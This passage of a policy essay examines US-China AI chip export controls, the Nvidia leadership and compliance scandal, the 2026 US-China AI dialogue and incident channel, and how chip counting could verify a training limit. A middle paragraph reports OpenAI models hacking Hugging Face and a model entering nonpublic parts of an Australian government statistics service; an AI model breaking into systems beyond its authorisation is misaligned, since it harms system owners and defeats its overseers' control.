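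On November 17, Nvidia's board set up a three-member committee on national security and export controls, led by director Suzanne Nora Johnson, as Inquisitr's *Nvidia creates 3-member export control panel as Jensen Huang exits* (2026) reported. Nvidia's security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the committee. The same day, Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board did not intend to bring Huang back.

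Nvidia's board reinstated Huang six days later by a unanimous vote. The day before the vote, Trump had called for Huang's return, saying it would be best for both Nvidia and the country. The board's decision followed an assessment involving senior US officials, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. Under the commercial peace thesis, companies should influence governments, but here a president publicly took sides on who should run a company that needed his government's licenses.

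Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law, but he wanted Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of export compliance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to know which Nvidia executives had been aware of possible failures. Global Times reported that Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, said Bessent and Lutnick should both answer questions about how the Commerce Department had enforced its rules. *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Justice Department subpoenaed the company as a witness, which does not mean that it suspects Nvidia of a crime.

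House investigators interviewed Huang on December 1 and Teter the next day. Huang said that responsibility for export compliance stopped with Teter, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman. Teter said that he had ordered Nvidia in October 2025 to stop selling to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia had blocked other companies in the same network since November. But Nvidia may not have told the server manufacturers that distribute its chips in Southeast Asia about the blocks, so some of the blocked companies might still have been able to buy the chips.

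John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China and had opposed the H20 sales, also accused Nvidia in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026) of secretly promising the Chinese Communist Party not to move critical technology to the United States. He said Teter had revealed the promise, which Nvidia allegedly made to get Chinese approval for buying Mellanox, an Israeli networking company, in 2020. If this is accurate, China used its power over a merger to influence where an American company invested, which is the kind of pressure Bradford and her colleagues describe.

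### Did lobbying restrain the race?

Lobbying restrained the American government somewhat, since Chinese companies could buy chips that a stricter policy would have denied them. But Nvidia was trying to sell chips, and never asked either government to build AI more slowly. When the Trump administration invited comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company proposed giving China access to leading American hardware, according to *Great Power Antinomies*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later won support for sales largely by presenting them as a way to beat Huawei, while Anthropic presented export controls as a way to stay ahead of China. Both arguments encouraged officials to think of AI as a competition to win.

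The access that Nvidia won was also unreliable, because it depended on licenses that officials could withdraw and on Huang's relationship with Trump. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, told Global Times that the United States "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". In trade expectations theory, a buyer that believes this will stockpile chips while it can and pay for substitutes. More sales under these conditions could therefore speed up China's AI development without making its leaders feel any safer.

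The scandal then made the chip trade itself look suspect. BIS released its remote-access rule four days after Huang resigned, though the scandal probably affected the rule's timing or severity more than the decision to issue it. Officials who approve chip sales now have reason to expect questions about their contacts with Nvidia.

Nvidia may become more cautious as well. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, expects Nvidia's new committee to lead to "self-imposed restrictions". After earlier blacklistings, American suppliers similarly dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not named. If Nvidia did the same, a Chinese company could lose access to chips that both governments were willing to let it buy.

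## Chip trade and cooperation on AI safety

American and Chinese officials have met a few times to discuss the dangers of AI. According to commercial peace theory, such talks should go better when trade is open. But there are no official talks from a period of open chip trade to compare these with, because the first took place 19 months after the October 2022 controls.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

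Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks when they met in California in November 2023, four weeks after BIS tightened its chip controls. Their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese one. The Americans had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over technology restrictions, but the Chinese delegation complained about them. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI. Each government published its own account of the meeting, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

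Biden and Xi got a little further in Lima on November 16, 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments probably gave up little, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The statement did not provide for inspections or cover other military uses of AI, such as software that warns leaders of an incoming attack. Sixteen days later, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, and China banned mineral exports to the United States the next day. Neither government withdrew the nuclear statement, so a safety commitment can apparently survive a trade dispute if keeping it requires little of either side.

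### AI joins the trade talks

Under President Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led AI talks with China. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, he said the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that they could talk because the United States was "in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). A month later, he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

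On September 20, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York to prepare for the Washington summit. They mainly discussed trade, but their teams also talked about AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The Geneva talks had gone through diplomats instead. The Americans proposed in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

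On September 24, the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi said that AI should always be "under human control", according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. By the end of the summit the governments had agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements:

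| | White House, September 25 | Chinese government, September 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

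The White House said both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, but the Chinese announcement kept the usual term. The two announcements otherwise nearly match, and neither commits either country to a safety standard or a limit on development. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote afterward that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

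### Did the November round meet?

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Chinese priorities were somewhat different. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from China's state broadcaster's social media account 玉渊谭天, cited a person close to the Chinese negotiators as saying they had run short of time in September and would take up specifics in November. The commentary suggested that the two sides define a "major risk" and decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report one. The agendas overlapped mainly on incident reporting.

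BIS released its rule on remote access to chips on November 16. Three days later, Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and said they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

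Bessent added on November 20 that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes beyond the Lima statement because it covers conventional weapons, but it is also vaguer. An officer could be "involved" by choosing each target or by approving a machine-generated list of a thousand targets. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

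The November round may not have taken place. The governments had announced no date by November 17, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as due that month. By December 5, there was no public report that it had taken place. Officials may have met privately, or the White House may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange it had promised.

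There is no public evidence that the incident channel works either. EconoTimes notes that public statements don't cover who would staff it, what counts as an incident or what a government should do after an alert. An AI incident is much harder to define than a nuclear one. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

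For example, OpenAI's models hacked the American model-sharing company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. OpenAI also disclosed that in June one of its models had entered nonpublic parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. A rule limited to attacks on the other country would probably cover neither case. Chinese officials would presumably still want to know about them, since the next target could be Chinese.

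Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A quick warning would help prevent this but would also reveal a weakness in the sender's AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution therefore suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking", and past experience supports the idea. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel that nobody uses in ordinary times may fail in a crisis in the same way.

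### Trade, fear or a wish for calm

The trade relationship might have produced the AI channel. Bessent and He negotiated both the trade terms and the AI channel, and Bessent presented the AI dialogue in the same speech as the new trade and investment boards. The September trade consultations were the eighth round, so officials had a regular place to meet, which the Geneva talks had not provided. But the governments met this often largely because of their trade war. Sales of AI chips are an even less likely cause of the AI channel, because Nvidia had stopped shipping to China by the time the leaders discussed guardrails in Shenzhen.

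Shared fear of AI incidents better explains what the channel is about. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they were slowing their AI development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). On September 23, they told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an international ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by ways for governments to verify each other's commitments and then a global alert system.

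Bessent made the American proposal three days before their speeches, so the speeches can't have prompted it. He had also talked of a safety protocol in May, before the Hugging Face attack. The summer's incidents may have turned a general plan for a protocol into a specific one for alerts. Still, if the two governments had been badly frightened, they would probably have decided who should answer the line. Ten weeks after the summit, there was no public sign that they had.

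The leaders may also have wanted AI agreements to keep the relationship calm, as they did with trade agreements. At the Washington summit they extended the trade truce and agreed to a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News. All the official AI talks since 2023 have come from a leaders' meeting, preparations for one, or a promise made at one. An AI statement without definitions is easy to announce at a summit. This would explain why the agreements are vague and when they were made, but not why the leaders chose an incident channel over some other gesture.

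These explanations are compatible. Officials probably got the idea because they feared incidents, and the leaders' wish for calm probably got it announced before anyone had settled the details. Trade helped mainly by bringing the right officials together, and chip sales seem to have helped little.

Bessent said in May that the American lead made talks possible. If he was right, chip controls may have helped by protecting that lead. In Stafford and Trager's model, too, a leader has reason to offer a pact when its rival is not too close. But Bessent was defending talks with a rival to an American audience, which gave him a reason to stress American strength.

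### What the timing can show

| Step on AI safety | Chip restriction close in time | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to hold talks, November 15, 2023 | Revised chip controls, October 17 | 29 days after |
| Geneva talks, May 14, 2024 | Some licenses to supply Huawei revoked, May 7 | 7 days after |
| Nuclear statement, November 16, 2024 | Memory and tool controls, December 2 | 16 days before |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 25, 2026 | Remote-access rule, November 16 | 52 days before |
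| "Minimum guardrails", November 19, 2026 | Remote-access rule, November 16 | 3 days after |

The dates rule out the strongest claim against export controls, that new restrictions make safety talks impossible. They don't show that restrictions are harmless, because China might have agreed to a second Geneva round or a working channel if the United States had stopped adding controls. They also can't show that restrictions helped. BIS issued chip rules so often that almost any meeting would have been close to one, and AI's growing capabilities gave both governments more reason to talk regardless of trade.

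It would be more informative to see whether China slows safety work after a new restriction. The November 2026 round was due just after the remote-access rule, but its delay probably began before the rule came out. The day after the rule, the governments had still announced no date, with less than two weeks of November left. Chinese officials had already told Bessent on November 6 of their "serious concern" over American restrictions, as Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) reported. Without the Chinese government's reasons, there is no way to tell whether the delay was administrative or a protest.

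### Trading chips for safety commitments

Linkage means making an agreement on one subject depend on concessions in another. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests at the September summit, according to Roytburg, so the United States has something to offer. It could allow more chip sales if China accepted inspections of its data centers or limits on training. It could also send the chips in monthly batches and stop if China broke its promises.

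Whether it makes sense to link chip sales to a safety commitment depends on how much each country would give up by making the commitment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prompt warnings about AI incidents would bring each country 10 units of benefit, and that each would lose 2 units by disclosing secrets. Both would gain 8 overall, so neither would need an extra incentive. Now suppose that a limit on training would bring China 20 units of benefit by reducing danger, but that China would lose 30 through slower progress. China would be 10 units worse off and would refuse. If the United States added chips worth 15 units to China, China would come out 5 ahead and could accept.

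| | Incident warnings | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to China | 10 | 20 |
| Cost to China | 2 | 30 |
| China's gain without chips | 8 | −10 |
| China's gain with chips worth 15 | Chips not needed | 5 |

A deal that exchanged chips for a limit on AI training would be worthwhile for the United States only if it gained more from the limit than it lost by selling the chips. The extra chips would also make the limit easier to break, so the deal would need better monitoring than a limit without chip sales.

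The main argument for keeping the chip trade separate from safety cooperation is that a dispute over one issue can disrupt cooperation on another. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. If incident warnings depended on chip sales, a dispute over chips could stop the warnings when the governments most needed them. Trading chips for warnings would also give China a reason to withhold warnings until it got better terms. Some of this risk already exists because the officials responsible for the AI dialogue also negotiate over trade.

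Trading away export controls would also encourage China to hold out for more concessions. The United States already took this risk in 2025, when it exchanged H20 chip licenses for magnets.

Linkage could also confirm some developing countries' suspicion that safety measures can be used to deny them technology. Pakistan warned the Security Council in September 2026 that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate it.

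In November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson similarly objected to "closed and exclusive" groups when asked about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

The complaint has some basis, because export controls do deny technology to other countries and only a few rich companies can easily afford the extensive testing that Anthropic and OpenAI propose. But a government could also use the complaint to avoid scrutiny of its own AI. Offering chips in return for safety commitments might weaken the complaint by showing that countries can regain access. It might also strengthen the complaint if countries see the offer as evidence that the United States uses access to control what others build.

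China has shown more interest in memory for its own AI processors than in finished chips such as the H200. Memory and chip-making tools would help it become self-sufficient, so the concessions China would value most are also the hardest to reverse. They would also make an AI agreement harder to verify.

### Counting chips to verify an agreement

Neither government would trust a limit on training without a way to catch cheating. Software is easy to copy and hide, but training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, and only a few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore proposes that countries gather their AI chips in data centers that inspectors can monitor.

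Inspectors could begin with the factories. TSMC would report how many processors it had made, and SK hynix, Samsung and Micron would report how many stacks of memory they had sold. Each H200 uses six stacks, so if six million stacks had been sold but TSMC reported far fewer than one million processors, inspectors would ask where the remaining memory had gone. A company would find it hard to falsify its figures unless its suppliers in other countries falsified theirs too.

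Each chip would then go on a register with its owner and location. Inspectors would not need to see them all. Suppose a country has registered 500,000 chips and secretly moves 10,000 of them, or 2%, to a hidden data center. If inspectors check 150 registered chips at random, the chance that at least one is missing is:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

Some of the checks could happen over a network. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other machine has. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 500 kilometers away. A cheat could delay the reply but couldn't make the signal travel faster, so a chip smuggled to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

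A location check doesn't show what a chip is doing or who is using it, since the user may be renting it from another country. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would compare these records with the developer's account of its training runs. His scheme also requires tracking the supply of chips, because a developer could otherwise train a forbidden model on chips inspectors didn't know about.

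China would have reason to distrust chips with such features if an American company designed them. China's internet regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips when it summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20. China might accept the features if engineers from both countries could examine them and they applied to American data centers too. But the White House would then have to accept foreign checks on American companies, which would be hard to reconcile with Kratsios's rejection of global governance.

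### Verification after self-sufficiency

All these methods work best while China gets its chips from factories abroad. Once Chinese companies make the processors, the memory and eventually the chipmaking tools, foreign suppliers can no longer provide an independent count of the chips, and inspectors have to rely on Chinese records or gain access to Chinese factories.

A small hidden share of production could matter. SemiAnalysis's forecast implied that CXMT could supply memory for about 250,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If China kept one in twenty of them off the register, it would have 12,500 hidden chips with the processing power of about 9,850 H200s. In theory, these could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model in 12 days. Random checks of registered chips would never find them.

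Satellite images and electricity records could still help to reveal a data center with 100,000 H200s, which uses 70 megawatts for the chips alone. But 10,000 H200s use only 7 megawatts and are much easier to hide at an ordinary industrial site. Verification would therefore become less precise as China became self-sufficient. It is already incomplete, since nobody knows how many smuggled chips are in China or where they are.

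People who want an AI agreement have reason to worry about export controls, even if the controls slow Chinese AI. If the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, they shorten the period in which foreign factories can provide a reliable count of China's chips. Selling China finished chips but not chipmaking tools might lengthen that period, though China's limits on the H200 show that it may refuse this.

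Supporters of controls reply that chip supply became a bargaining tool only because the United States restricted it. Before 2018, most Chinese companies could buy American chips freely, so offering access would have gained the United States nothing in a negotiation. The Cold War technology embargo similarly gave American negotiators something to offer during arms control talks. If China would have built its own chip industry anyway, as its conduct in solar equipment and electric cars suggests, controls may have given the United States leverage without doing much to hinder future verification.

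That leverage lasts only until China can do without foreign supplies. By December 2026 the United States had used some of it to get rare earths, but had not publicly offered to relax any chip control in return for a commitment on AI safety.
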